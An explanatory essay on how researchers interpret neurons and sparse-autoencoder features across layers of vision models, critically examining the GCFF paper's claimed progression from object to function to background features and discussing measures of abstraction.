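# Specific, functional and background features across the layers of vision models

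## How researchers read what a layer responds to

A vision model is a program that turns a photograph into numbers, which other programs can use to name the object in the picture or to find similar pictures. It works in stages called layers. The first layer works on the pixels, and each later layer works on the output of the one before it. People have long described the layers as progressing from simple concepts to abstract ones. Testing whether this is true requires a way to find out what each layer responds to.

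In July 2026, Tang, Qi and colleagues published a new version of the claim in *Emergent Hierarchical Monosemantic Neurons from the Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm*. They trained a small three-layer network on top of an existing vision model and reported that its first layer responds to specific objects, its second to things with a shared function and its third to backgrounds. Their evidence for this order is mostly the photographs that make each unit of the network most active. Judging this evidence requires knowing what a unit is, where the photographs come from and how a person names a concept from twenty photographs.

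### From an image to activations

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for vision models, enters the model as 150,528 numbers, one each for the red, green and blue of every pixel. Each layer computes a new list of numbers from the list it receives, and each new number comes from one unit, called a neuron. The neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is called the neuron's activation for that image. Training sets the weights, and nobody decides beforehand what a neuron in the middle of a network should respond to, so researchers have to find out afterwards.

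Most of the recent work concerns the vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) applied directly to sequences of image patches in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*. The model cuts the picture into small square patches and processes them much as a language model processes the words of a sentence. Patches of 16 by 16 pixels divide a 224-pixel image into 196 patches. The model keeps a separate list of numbers for each patch, so a single neuron yields 196 activations per image. *From Colors to Classes* (Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues, 2025) examined four transformers, each with 12 blocks (a block is a small group of layers that the design repeats) and 768 output neurons per block, for a total of 9,216 neurons per model.

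The vision model finally condenses everything into the embedding, a single list of numbers for the whole image. Tang and colleagues feed this embedding into their own network, so its first layer comes after the vision model's last. "First layer" therefore means something quite different in the two networks. Each neuron in Tang and colleagues' network gives one number per image and has no access to the separate patches.

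### The models and the photographs

The 2026 paper uses CLIP as its underlying model, which OpenAI trained on captions. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. CLIP has two halves, one that turns an image into an embedding (a list of numbers) and one that does the same for a text. Each training step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and moves the embedding of every image towards that of its own text and away from those of the other texts. CLIP measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is high when two embeddings point in nearly the same direction. Similarity in CLIP therefore depends heavily on what people write next to pictures.

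DINOv2, from Meta, is a useful comparison with CLIP because Oquab, Darcet and colleagues (2023, *DINOv2*) trained it without text, on 142 million images with no labels or captions. A "student" network and a "teacher" network receive different crops of the same photograph, and training adjusts the student to match the teacher's output. The teacher is a running average of the student's earlier versions. The student also learns to match the teacher's output for patches hidden from it. Oquab and colleagues argue that captions only approximate what an image contains, and that training on them limits what a model retains. If an order of layers appeared in CLIP but not in DINOv2, language would be an obvious possible cause.

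Most researchers take their test photographs from ImageNet. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the version in common use, which has 1,000 classes, about 1.28 million training images and 50,000 validation images, 50 for each class. Each image has one label, which names one object, so the label on a photograph of a boat doesn't mention the water behind it. The classes also vary in how specific they are. For example, 120 of them are dog breeds.

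ImageNet's classes come from WordNet, a database of English begun by a group at Princeton University in 1985. WordNet groups words by meaning, so "crane" has one entry for the bird and another for the machine. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) notes that ImageNet also keeps the two as separate classes. Links of the form "is a kind of" join the entries, leading from Norfolk terrier to terrier, hunting dog, dog and then canine. WordNet is strictly a graph, since a dog is both a canine and a domestic animal, but people usually call it a tree. *YOLO9000* (2016), a paper on object detection, had to simplify the graph to get a tree. Russakovsky and colleagues chose the 1,000 classes so that none lies above another, which means "Norfolk terrier" and "terrier" can't both be classes. The tree gives researchers a ready-made scale from narrow kinds of thing to broad ones,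 but it doesn't cover the surroundings in a photograph unless they happen to be the labelled object.

### Reading one neuron

To find out what a neuron responds to, a researcher runs every image in a test set through the network and records the neuron's activation for each one. With ImageNet's validation set, this gives 50,000 numbers. In a vision transformer, the neuron has an activation for each patch, so she must first reduce these to one number per image, for instance by taking the highest. She then sorts the images by activation and keeps the top ones. Tang and colleagues keep 20, which would be 0.04 per cent of a set the size of ImageNet's.

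The researcher then looks at the twenty photographs and asks what they have in common. If all of them show glasses of eggnog, she writes down "eggnog". ImageNet has 50 validation images of eggnog, so a neuron for this one class can fill all twenty places. Other neurons are harder to name. One set in the 2026 paper contains chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks, and the researcher has to work out that these things fasten or link. She has to supply the name herself because the activations only rank the images. *What Do We Understand About Convolutional Networks?* (2018), a survey, listed the subjectivity of such interpretations as a major limitation of these methods and noted that they usually rest on visual inspection by the people who devised the method.

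Reading thousands of neurons by eye takes a lot of work, so some researchers automate it. Tang and colleagues first compute the average pairwise cosine similarity between the CLIP embeddings of each neuron's top 20 images, and keep the 20 neurons per layer with the highest scores. GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI language model that also accepts images, then writes a caption for each photograph, covering its objects, central focus, colour and scene. The same model also writes one sentence from the photographs that states what recurs in them. Two judges, GPT-5.4-mini again and Google's Gemini-3-Flash, then mark each caption 1 if the stated concept is present and 0 if it is absent. The alignment score is the share of ones, so a neuron whose sentence fits 17 of 20 captions scores 0.85.

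Dorszewski and colleagues instead used a method called CLIP-Dissect. It takes the images that most activate a neuron from a pool of 113,305, compares them with a list of 20,000 common English words, and picks the word that CLIP matches to them best. This is fast, and researchers don't have to write sentences, but the label is always a single word from the list. A neuron that responds to things used for fastening gets a good label only if the list contains a word that fits and CLIP connects that word with all the images.

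How researchers display the images matters too. For a vision transformer, they can show which patch of each photograph drove the activation, and *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found that this makes a great difference in early layers. One of its examples is a first-layer detector for L-shaped corners, which is active only when the corner falls within a single patch. The photographs that activate it may have nothing else in common, so a reader who saw only whole photographs would probably dismiss the detector as meaningless.

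Even when researchers take a neuron's top images at face value, they often can't name what it responds to. A user study by the CLIP-Dissect team, cited by Dorszewski and colleagues, found that around 20 to 30 per cent of neurons have no simple label.

### Neurons, directions and sparse autoencoders

A common reason for the failure is that the neuron responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one recognisable concept monosemantic. The usual explanation is that a model has to represent far more properties of images than it has neurons, so it spreads each property over many neurons and uses each neuron for many properties.

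Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and a picture of a cat produces the activations (0.8, 0.6) while a picture of a car produces (0.8, −0.6). The first neuron gives 0.8 in both cases, so its top images will be a mix of cats and cars. A researcher can tell the two apart by multiplying the activations by 0.8 and 0.6 and adding the products, which gives 1 for the cat and only 0.28 for the car. Such a weighted sum reads the layer along a direction. A single neuron is the special case in which one weight is 1 and all the others are 0, and there is no general reason for a model's concepts to line up with single neurons. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, a study of DINOv2 from Harvard's Kempner Institute, conclude that neurons "are not the natural unit of interpretability". On this view, features, the properties that a model responds to, are directions nearly at right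 angles to one another.

That leaves the problem of finding the right directions among infinitely many. The standard tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. In the variant used by *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, it computes

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}})\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,z + b_{\mathrm{pre}}.$$

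Here *x* is the layer's list of activations and *z* is a list of candidate features, normally much longer than *x*. The operation TopK keeps the *k* largest entries of *z* and sets the rest to zero. The second formula approximately rebuilds *x* from the entries that remain. Training adjusts the weights, which are the matrices *W* and the offset *b*, to reduce the error between *x* and its reconstruction. Because only *k* features can be active at once, training favors features that each stand for something that recurs in many images. Fel and colleagues obtained 32,000 features from DINOv2 in a similar way.

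There is decent evidence that SAEs make a layer easier to interpret. In the 2025 transformer study, the researchers sampled 640 displays per layer, some for raw neurons and some for SAE features. Without knowing which was which, they rated each display as interpretable (1), maybe interpretable (0.5) or not interpretable (0). They also recruited 16 people from outside the field. Both groups found the features easier to interpret than the neurons in every layer. The test measured only ease of interpretation, and people still interpret SAE features the same way as neurons, by looking at their top images.

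Tang and colleagues want monosemantic neurons without an SAE. They object that an SAE rebuilds activity as a sum of directions, so it will miss any concept that no single direction expresses, however many features it has. Their module is meant to avoid this because its neurons are non-linear functions of CLIP's embedding. However, its first layer differs less from an SAE than this suggests. By their formula, a first-layer neuron takes a weighted sum of the embedding and replaces negative values with zero, so it still reads CLIP along one direction, without the negative half of the scale. Only the second and third layers can combine these readings into something that no single direction in the embedding would give.

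### From edges to objects

The idea that abstraction rises with depth is older than these models. In 1962 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to a bar or edge at one angle in one small part of the visual field, and other cells that respond to the same angle over a wider area. They proposed that the second kind combines the output of the first. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), Zeiler and Fergus looked for something comparable in artificial networks. They set all but one activation in a layer to zero and ran the computation backwards to the pixels, which gave a picture of the pattern behind that activation. *How convolutional neural network see the world* (2018), a survey, shows the method's results for a five-layer stack, with edges and corners in the first two layers and textures such as mesh patterns in the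 third. Objects appear in higher layers, and textbooks usually place parts of objects, such as wheels or faces, between the textures and the objects.

The design of the networks of that period accounts for some of this order. A neuron in a convolutional network takes its input from a small window of the layer below, often 3 by 3 positions. With windows of that size, its receptive field, the region of the image that can affect it, is 3 pixels wide in the first layer, 5 in the second and 7 in the third. Real networks also shrink the image between layers, so the fields grow faster than that, but the early ones stay small. Training cannot make a neuron with a 3-pixel field respond to a dog that is 150 pixels wide. This constraint keeps objects out of the early layers, but it doesn't force them into the late ones or require textures to come before parts.

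Vision transformers are not limited to small receptive fields in their early layers. Their layers use attention to exchange information between patches. For every patch, the model computes how relevant each of the patches is to it, then adds up their contributions in proportion. A patch in the top left corner can draw on one in the bottom right in the first block. Dorszewski and colleagues point out that a transformer could therefore, in principle, respond to whole objects from the start. Yet in all four transformers they studied, including CLIP and DINOv2, they found colours and textures early and objects late, which small receptive fields cannot explain.

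In the module that Tang and colleagues trained, each first-layer neuron receives CLIP's finished embedding of the entire image, including the background. If the module's neurons do shift across layers from responding to specific things, such as eggnog, to responding to backgrounds, such as stretches of water behind the subject, the cause must be how the researchers trained the module or how they chose and interpreted its neurons.

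## The reported order: objects, then functions, then backgrounds

Tang and colleagues developed Group-Contrastive Forward-Forward (GCFF) to get monosemantic neurons without a sparse autoencoder (SAE). GCFF trains each layer separately, whereas the usual procedure trains all layers together using the errors in the final output. They developed it because SAEs have known faults and because the brain seems to develop selective cells, ordered from simple to abstract, by learning locally.

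### The case against sparse autoencoders

Tang and colleagues object that an SAE's training does not determine which features it learns. An overlapping team had worked out the theory seven months earlier in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tang, Saini and colleagues, 2025). They assumed the most favourable case, in which a layer's activity really is a sum of concept directions and each concept is rarely present. Even then, an SAE with more features than there are concepts can reduce its reconstruction error to practically zero in many different ways, and some of these solutions contain none of the true concepts.

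Training can also stop at a poor solution. The smallest example in *A Unified Theory* has two concepts, which produce the activity (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an SAE with two features. Suppose one feature is active for both concepts and the other for neither. The SAE then rebuilds both concepts as (½, ½), and the squared errors add to 1. One feature per concept would bring the error to zero. But no small change to the encoder alone, or to the decoder alone, reduces the error, so training can get stuck with one polysemantic feature and one dead one.

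Experiments on language models support the complaint. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. When they trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one layer of Meta's Llama 3 8B, only 30 per cent of the features recurred across runs. SAEs using the TopK operation depended more on the starting weights than an older type did.

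That 30 per cent is probably less serious than it sounds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild a layer's activity and preserve the model's predictions. The others each have little effect and mostly respond to rare surface details. Together, they occupy much the same few dimensions in every run, but each run divides those dimensions up differently. Tang, Saini and colleagues also propose a repair called feature anchoring, which ties some of the SAE's features to directions that the researchers already know. The instability is real, but it isn't clear that it calls for a different kind of network. A GCFF module also starts from random weights, so its neurons might vary between runs too.

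*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) provides the best-known evidence for Tang and colleagues' objection that an SAE misses concepts with no single direction. The researchers found that in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activity for the days of the week lies on a circle, in calendar order. If Monday is at the top of the circle, Tuesday and Sunday are at the same height, so identifying the day also requires its left-to-right position. When the researchers intervened on the circle in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they found evidence that the models use it to add days together.

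This example supports Tang and colleagues less than it might seem to. Engels and colleagues discovered the circles by grouping similar SAE features, so the SAE had captured the concept, spread over many features. They also still call the circle linear in one sense, because it lies in a plane within the layer's activity. Their findings concern text, so they don't show that CLIP, the vision model in the GCFF experiments, has visual concepts that no direction can represent.

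An SAE returns its features as a flat list that doesn't show which features are broader than others. Nested concepts also cause a fault called feature absorption. If an SAE has a feature for Norfolk terriers, its feature for dogs may respond to every dog except Norfolk terriers, because the narrower feature already accounts for them. Tang, Saini and colleagues showed that nested concepts naturally lead training towards such solutions. Tang and colleagues hoped that a stack of layers would separate the narrow concepts from the broad ones.

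### The analogy with the brain

Tang and colleagues attribute the hierarchy of selective cells in the visual cortex to local learning, in which each connection changes in response to nearby activity, without an error signal from the system's output. They therefore asked whether a network that learns one layer at a time would develop similar neurons.

Neuroscientists don't agree that the brain learns without such error signals. Tang and colleagues cite a 2020 review by Lillicrap, Santoro and colleagues, *Backpropagation and the brain*, which accepts that the cortex could hardly deliver the exact signals that artificial networks use, but argues that feedback connections in the cortex may produce differences in activity that approximate these signals locally. If that is right, the brain learns through a local mechanism but still follows something like a global error, so its selective cells are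 weaker evidence for purely layer-by-layer training.

### Forward-forward training

Backpropagation is the standard way to train a network. It compares the network's output with the right answer, then works backwards from the last layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to the error. Training then adjusts every layer to improve the final output. Geoffrey Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm replaces the backward pass with a second forward pass and gives each layer its own objective.

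*Emergent representations in networks trained with the Forward-Forward algorithm* (Tosato, Basile and colleagues, 2023) describes how the algorithm trains a network to classify handwritten digits. The researcher writes a label into the edge of each image as a bright pixel, whose position stands for one of the ten digits. A picture of a 7 with the label 7 is a positive example, and the same picture with the label 3 is a negative one. A layer's goodness is a single number for how active the layer is overall, such as the sum of its squared activations. Training changes the layer's weights to raise goodness for positive examples and lower it for negative ones. The weights then stay fixed, and the next layer trains on this layer's activations. To classify a new picture, the program tries all ten labels and chooses the one with the highest goodness.

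The program rescales each list of activations to a standard length before passing it to the next layer. Positive examples leave the first layer with large activations, so without rescaling, the second layer could separate them from negative examples by size alone and would learn nothing new. After rescaling, (1, 0, 2, 1) and (2, 0, 4, 2) are the same list.

*HCL-FF* (Yao, Chen and Kuo, 2026) points out a drawback of this rescaling. The objective acts only on the size of the activations, which rescaling removes. The next layer receives only the pattern of relative activations, which the objective has left unconstrained. In plain forward-forward training, therefore, no layer learns to prepare useful input for the next, and this matters for any claim about a hierarchy.

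Tosato and colleagues also trained networks with three layers of 784 neurons each on handwritten digits and counted how many neurons were consistently active for a given digit. The first layer averaged 2.7 such neurons with forward-forward training and about 288 in an ordinary network trained by backpropagation. When they used backpropagation to train a network on the forward-forward objective, the first-layer average was 6.1. At least in that layer, most of the selectivity came from the objective, and it made little difference whether the layers learned separately. If the same is true of GCFF, its resemblance to the brain does little to explain its selective neurons.

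### Pairs of images

Photographs without labels need another kind of negative example. For digits, Hinton used a mask to combine pieces of two images, which gave shapes with realistic strokes that were not digits. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) note in *Self-Contrastive Forward-Forward Algorithm* that this method does not extend well to more complex images, and they replaced it with pairs. An image paired with itself is a positive example, and an image paired with a different one is negative.

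The network initially takes the two images of a pair side by side, each with its own set of weights. Chen and colleagues proved that training drives both sets towards the same values, so the network can instead add the two images and use one set. For images *x* and *x′*, the positive example is then *x* + *x* and the negative example is *x* + *x′*.

A little algebra shows why such sums lead to selective neurons. Suppose that a neuron's activation is *a* for one image and *b* for another, and that simply adding the images adds the activations. The two positive examples give activations of 2*a* and 2*b*, with an average square of 2*a*² + 2*b*². The negative example gives *a* + *b*. The difference in goodness is

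$$2a^2 + 2b^2 - (a+b)^2 = (a-b)^2.$$

If the neuron responds equally to both images, the difference is zero and the neuron is useless for the task. With activations of 3 and 3, for example, positive and negative examples both score 36. With activations of 3 and 0, the positive examples score 18 on average and the negative example scores 9. Training therefore favours neurons that respond to some images and not to others, even though the objective, unlike an SAE's, doesn't limit how many neurons can be active at once.

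### How GCFF works

GCFF applies this idea to CLIP's embeddings instead of pixels, and adds labels. Tang and colleagues divide each layer's neurons into groups, one for each coarse category (a set of image classes that share a training label, such as all dog breeds). Images of dogs go to the dog group, and the contrast takes place within the category. A neuron in the dog group can't reduce its loss by being equally active for all dogs. It has to distinguish some pictures of dogs from others, perhaps by breed, but possibly also by pose or setting.

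In each training step, the program takes the embeddings of a batch of images from CLIP, whose own weights do not change. It adds embeddings together to form positive and negative pairs and sends each pair to the group for its category. For a group of *M* neurons with activations *y*, the goodness *G* is the mean squared activation, and the loss *L* compares it with two fixed thresholds, θ<sub>pos</sub> and θ<sub>neg</sub>:

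$$G = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} y_m^2, \qquad L = -\log\sigma(G_{\mathrm{pos}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pos}}) - \log\sigma(\theta_{\mathrm{neg}} - G_{\mathrm{neg}}).$$

The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when positive pairs score well above their threshold and negative pairs score well below theirs.

Suppose a group has four neurons and both thresholds are 1. A positive pair produces the activations (1, 0, 2, 1). Their squares are 1, 0, 4 and 1, so the goodness is 6/4 = 1.5. That is 0.5 above the threshold, so σ(0.5) is about 0.62 and the loss is −log 0.62, or about 0.47. A negative pair produces (2, 0, 2, 0), with a goodness of 2. This should be below the threshold but is 1 above it, so σ(−1) is about 0.27 and the loss is about 1.31. The program changes the group's weights slightly in the direction that reduces the total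 loss of 1.79. If, after more steps, the negative pair produces (1, 0, 1, 0), its goodness is 0.5 and its loss has fallen to about 0.47.

Goodness is an average over neurons, so it doesn't depend on which ones are active. Activations of (2.45, 0, 0, 0) would also give the positive pair a goodness of 1.5. The formula therefore doesn't require each neuron to represent one concept. Tang and colleagues instead attribute the monosemantic neurons they report to the architecture, with its separate groups.

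The second layer takes the first layer's activations as input and learns from its own loss, and the third does the same with the second layer's activations. No error signal passes back between layers. The labels mark which images belong to the same category, but no layer gets any information about how broad its features should be. This is what Tang and colleagues mean by saying that the order emerged without supervision of the level of abstraction.

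Yao and colleagues do give their layers such information. They group the classes of a dataset into a tree, train the early layers of their 17-layer network to separate only its broadest branches, and train later layers to make progressively finer distinctions. They chose this order because separating all the classes at once is too hard for an early layer. It is nearly the reverse of the order that Tang and colleagues report, in which the narrowest features come first. This comparison does not show whether depth alone could produce Tang and colleagues' order in GCFF.

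### The experiment and its scores

Tang and colleagues used the embeddings of CLIP ViT-L/14, a large version of the model that cuts images into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. They trained three-layer modules on two datasets, STL-10 and ImageNet. STL-10 has 10 classes of animals and vehicles, and they used each class as a category. They merged ImageNet's 1,000 classes into about 300 coarse categories, which average just over three classes each, though a category for all dog breeds is far larger.

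Tang and colleagues report alignment scores for 430 neurons and 8,600 images. The scores averaged 0.829 with one AI judge and 0.824 with the other, so a neuron's explanatory sentence fitted, on average, between 16 and 17 of its 20 captions.

The judges gave the same mark to 91.0 per cent of the captions and differed on roughly 770. Some of this agreement would be expected by chance, since two judges who approved 82.9 and 82.4 per cent of the captions at random would agree 71 per cent of the time. The kappa statistic corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance, which gives (91 − 71)/(100 − 71), or about 0.69. Tang and colleagues report 0.687. People usually regard such a value as substantial agreement, though it is less impressive than 91 per cent.

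Tang and colleagues treat a score of 0.5 as the threshold for a meaningful neuron, citing *BrainExplore* (2025), which looks for interpretable patterns in fMRI scans of people's brains. The same threshold may not suit both, because researchers can read an artificial network's activations exactly, while fMRI is a much less direct record of brain activity. The averages are far above 0.5 anyway.

The total of 430 neurons is harder to understand. Tang and colleagues say they kept 20 neurons per layer, which would give 120 neurons and 2,400 images over three layers and two datasets. The paper does not explain the other 310, and 430 is not a multiple of 20. Readers therefore can't tell how strictly the team selected the neurons behind the average scores.

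In a separate test, Tang and colleagues trained image classifiers from scratch with GCFF. The classifiers reached 75.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 49.9 per cent on CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs. Tang and colleagues call these results the state of the art for forward-forward methods, but Yao and colleagues had reported 91.68 and 70.09 per cent two months earlier.

### The three examples

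Tang and colleagues present a first-layer neuron whose top images all show eggnog, so a single word describes the whole set.

The neuron that responds to chains, knots, padlocks, necklaces and hooks is in the second layer. These objects don't look much alike, since a padlock is solid metal and a knot may be in soft rope. Tang and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to the objects' shared function of fastening or linking things.

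The example for the third layer is a neuron whose images have water in the background. The subject in front of the water varies, which Tang and colleagues take to mean that the neuron responds to the surroundings. They call such features "environmental" and consider them the most abstract of the three kinds. The judges could give credit for a background because the captions mention the scene.

An appendix shows more neurons from every layer, for both STL-10 and ImageNet, so the order does not depend on three hand-picked cases alone. Still, Tang and colleagues judge by inspection that the concepts become more abstract from layer to layer, and they have no measure of abstraction. The alignment score measures only how well a description fits, so a neuron for eggnog and a neuron for watery backgrounds would both score 1 if their descriptions fitted all 20 captions. Examples also can't show what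 a layer lacks, so finding a neuron for water in the third layer doesn't rule out several in the first.

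## What makes one feature more abstract than another

Tang and colleagues illustrate their hierarchy with neurons for "Golden Retriever", "various dogs" and "animal scenes". Each step widens the category, but the step from dogs to animal scenes also brings in the setting. Their results start with "concrete" objects and end with properties that don't depend on what is in the foreground. Water is concrete and can also appear behind almost anything, so being concrete and being independent of the foreground are not opposite ends of one scale.

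People use "abstract" for at least four properties of a feature. Complexity is how much computation it takes to get the feature from pixels. Generality is how broad a category the feature represents. Invariance is how much else in the image can change without affecting the feature's response. Distance from appearance is how different the things it responds to look from one another. Researchers have a measure for each property, though the one for distance from appearance is only a rough proxy.

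### Complexity

The familiar claim that vision models go from edges to objects is about complexity. A network can detect an edge by comparing a few neighbouring pixels, but it needs many steps to detect a dog's face.

Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, turned this idea into a score. They trained ResNet50, a convolutional network, on ImageNet and extracted 10,000 features, each a direction in the activity of its second-to-last layer. For each feature, they measured how well a weighted sum of an earlier layer's activations could predict the feature's value. They repeated this across the network and averaged the results:

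$$K = 1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{\ell=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}(z)\,R^2_\ell.$$

Here *z* is the feature's value, *n* is the number of layers and *R*²<sub>ℓ</sub> is the share of the variation in *z* that layer ℓ predicts. The variance of *z* is usually close to 1, so *K* runs from about 0 for a simple feature to about 1 for a complex one. (One sentence in the paper's main text reverses this scale, but the formula and the appendix match the description here.) Suppose the four layers of a network predict a colour feature with *R*² values of 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. The average is 0.9, so the complexity is 0.1. If the values for a whisker feature are 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8, the average is 0.3 and the complexity is 0.7.

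Fel and colleagues sorted the features into 150 clusters and examined 30 of them. The simplest included sky, sea, lines and blurred backgrounds, while the most complex included ears, whiskers and insect legs. More complex features tended to emerge later in training, with a correlation of about 0.5, which suggests that the score reflects how difficult a feature is for the network.

By this measure, water is less abstract than whiskers. This fits poorly with an ordering that puts water in the last layer, although the two results concern different networks. A complexity score also depends on where the computation starts. Tang and colleagues' module starts from CLIP's finished embedding, so if a weighted sum of that embedding is enough to compute the eggnog and water features, both have near-zero complexity within the module.

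The score assumes that each layer makes a feature as easy as possible to read with a weighted sum. A layer might instead prepare a feature in a form that only later layers can use, and the score would then overstate the feature's complexity.

### Generality

WordNet's links order categories from narrow to broad, so researchers can use them to measure how general a feature is. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025) did this for SAE features of DINOv2 in *Analyzing Hierarchical Structure in Vision Models with Sparse Autoencoders*.

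Let *C<sub>k</sub>* be the set of ImageNet classes to which feature *k* responds. For any WordNet category *h*, let *L*(*h*) be the set of ImageNet classes at or below it. A hypernym is a broader category, as "dog" is for "terrier". The lowest common hypernym of the feature's classes is the narrowest category that contains all of them:

$$h_k = \underset{h\,:\,C_k \subseteq L(h)}{\mathrm{argmin}}\ |L(h)|.$$

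Olson and colleagues then compute two numbers:

$$\mathrm{Height}(C_k) = \frac{1}{|C_k|}\sum_{\omega \in C_k}\mathrm{dist}(\omega, h_k), \qquad \mathrm{Coverage}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{|L(h_k)|}.$$

Height is the average number of links from the classes a feature responds to up to their lowest common hypernym. Coverage is the share of the ImageNet classes under that hypernym that the feature responds to. A feature for all dogs has a positive height and a coverage of 1. A feature for half the dog breeds could have a similar height, but its coverage would be about 0.5.

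One of their features responds to orcas and grey whales. In WordNet, the orca is three links below "whale", through "dolphin" and "toothed whale", and the grey whale is two links below it, through "baleen whale". The height is the average, (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. ImageNet has no other whales, so the coverage is 2/2 = 1. The next category up, "cetacean", contains the same two ImageNet classes, so the formula alone gives a tie, and "whale" is chosen because it is the "lowest" category.

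Another feature, from the 24th of DINOv2's 40 layers, responds to seven species of bird and has a coverage of 0.119. ImageNet has 59 classes of bird, and 7/59 is 0.119, so the lowest common hypernym must be "bird". The feature's height depends on which seven species it responds to, because WordNet divides some birds more finely than others. The ostrich is two links below "bird" and the American robin is four. A feature can therefore gain height just because WordNet has more intermediate categories in that part of the tree.

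The bird feature can be coherent despite its low coverage. If someone drew seven ImageNet classes at random, the chance that all would be birds is about 1 in 570 million. But we can't tell from coverage what the seven have in common. The feature might be an incomplete detector of birds, or it might respond to something that these species share and the other 52 bird classes lack, such as a colour or a typical setting.

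High coverage also rarely arises by chance. In a follow-up paper, *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), the same team counted features with a coverage above 0.99 across all of DINOv2's layers. They found 479 among 491,520 SAE features (about one in a thousand), 6 among the same number of random vectors and none among the model's 61,440 original neurons. Narrow features can also score high, because a feature for a single class automatically has a coverage of 1, so Olson and colleagues read coverage together with height.

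In WordNet, every link is the same kind of step, but people don't treat all levels of a category alike. In 1976 the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues asked people to list the attributes of things at three levels, such as furniture, chair and kitchen chair. People listed few attributes that all furniture shares, many that chairs share and only slightly more for kitchen chairs. Chairs also have similar outlines, and people use similar movements to sit on them. The researchers called "chair" a basic-level category, "furniture" a superordinate one and "kitchen chair" a subordinate one. For living things, participants treated the more general "bird" and "fish" as basic, although the researchers had expected "robin" and "trout" to be.

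The basic level is roughly the most general level at which members of a category still look alike. Going from "kitchen chair" to "chair" loses little of the shared look, while going from "chair" to "furniture" loses most of it. The follow-up paper describes its SAE features as capturing "superordinate concepts", but whales look much alike, so a whale feature is superordinate only in the sense that it is more general than ImageNet's whale classes.

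### Invariance

A feature is invariant to something if its response stays the same when that thing changes. An eggnog feature may be invariant to the shape of the glass, and a water feature to the kind of boat. One feature can be more invariant than another only with respect to a particular change. For example, a perfect eggnog detector is invariant to the background and a perfect water detector is invariant to the foreground, so neither is more invariant overall.

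Invariance also differs from generality. As an example of the brain's hierarchy, Tang and colleagues cite a 2005 study in which Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded single neurons in patients with epilepsy. One neuron responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her and her written name. Its response was highly invariant, since it held across very different images, yet the neuron represented only one person.

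Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) offered a precise test, called cross-condition generalisation, in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. They recorded neurons in monkeys that saw one of four images and had to hold or release a button. The correct response to each image, and whether it earned a reward, depended on which of two contexts applied. The context switched without warning after 50 to 70 trials, and the images didn't reveal which context applied, so the monkeys had to infer it from recent trials.

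Bernardi and colleagues tested whether the neurons represented context abstractly by training a linear decoder, which compares a weighted sum of neural activity with a threshold. For example, they trained it to tell the two contexts apart on rewarded trials only, then tested it on unrewarded trials. If it still worked, the neurons represented context in a way that didn't depend on reward. They averaged the decoder's accuracy over all the ways of choosing training and test conditions, and counted a variable as abstract if the average was significantly better than it would be if the activity for each condition were placed at random.

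Ordinary testing is much easier to pass because the decoder trains on some trials from every condition and is then tested on new trials from the same conditions. It can succeed by learning each condition separately.

The same test would work for water in photographs. Suppose that two layers, each with three neurons, produce these activations:

| Photograph | Layer A | Layer B |
|---|---|---|
| Ship in a dry dock | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
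| Ship at sea | (0, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
| Duck on a lawn | (1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Duck on a pond | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 0, 1) |

A decoder trained only on the ship photographs learns in both layers that water is present when the second neuron is active. In layer A, this rule also works for the ducks. In layer B, it classifies the duck on the lawn as in water and the duck on the pond as on land. A decoder trained on all four kinds of photograph can still detect water in layer B without error, for instance by checking whether the second activation plus twice the third, minus the first, exceeds 0.5. Both layers therefore contain the information about water, but only layer A represents it independently of the subject.

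Layer A's first neuron distinguishes ducks from ships, so the layer also represents the subject of the image. A layer can thus represent water abstractly without losing information about the object in front of it. Bernardi and colleagues similarly found that neurons in all three brain areas they recorded represented several variables abstractly at once and still allowed a decoder to separate many other groupings of the conditions.

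*Learning shapes neural geometry in the primate prefrontal cortex* reports a more recent use of the test. The researchers trained a decoder to tell two contexts apart when blue and green signalled them, then tested it when pink and khaki did. At the start of learning, neurons selective for context with one pair of colours tended not to be selective for it with the other. By the end, the decoder generalised from one pair to the other. This kind of abstraction can therefore develop with learning among the same neurons, without any move to a later layer.

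### Distance from appearance

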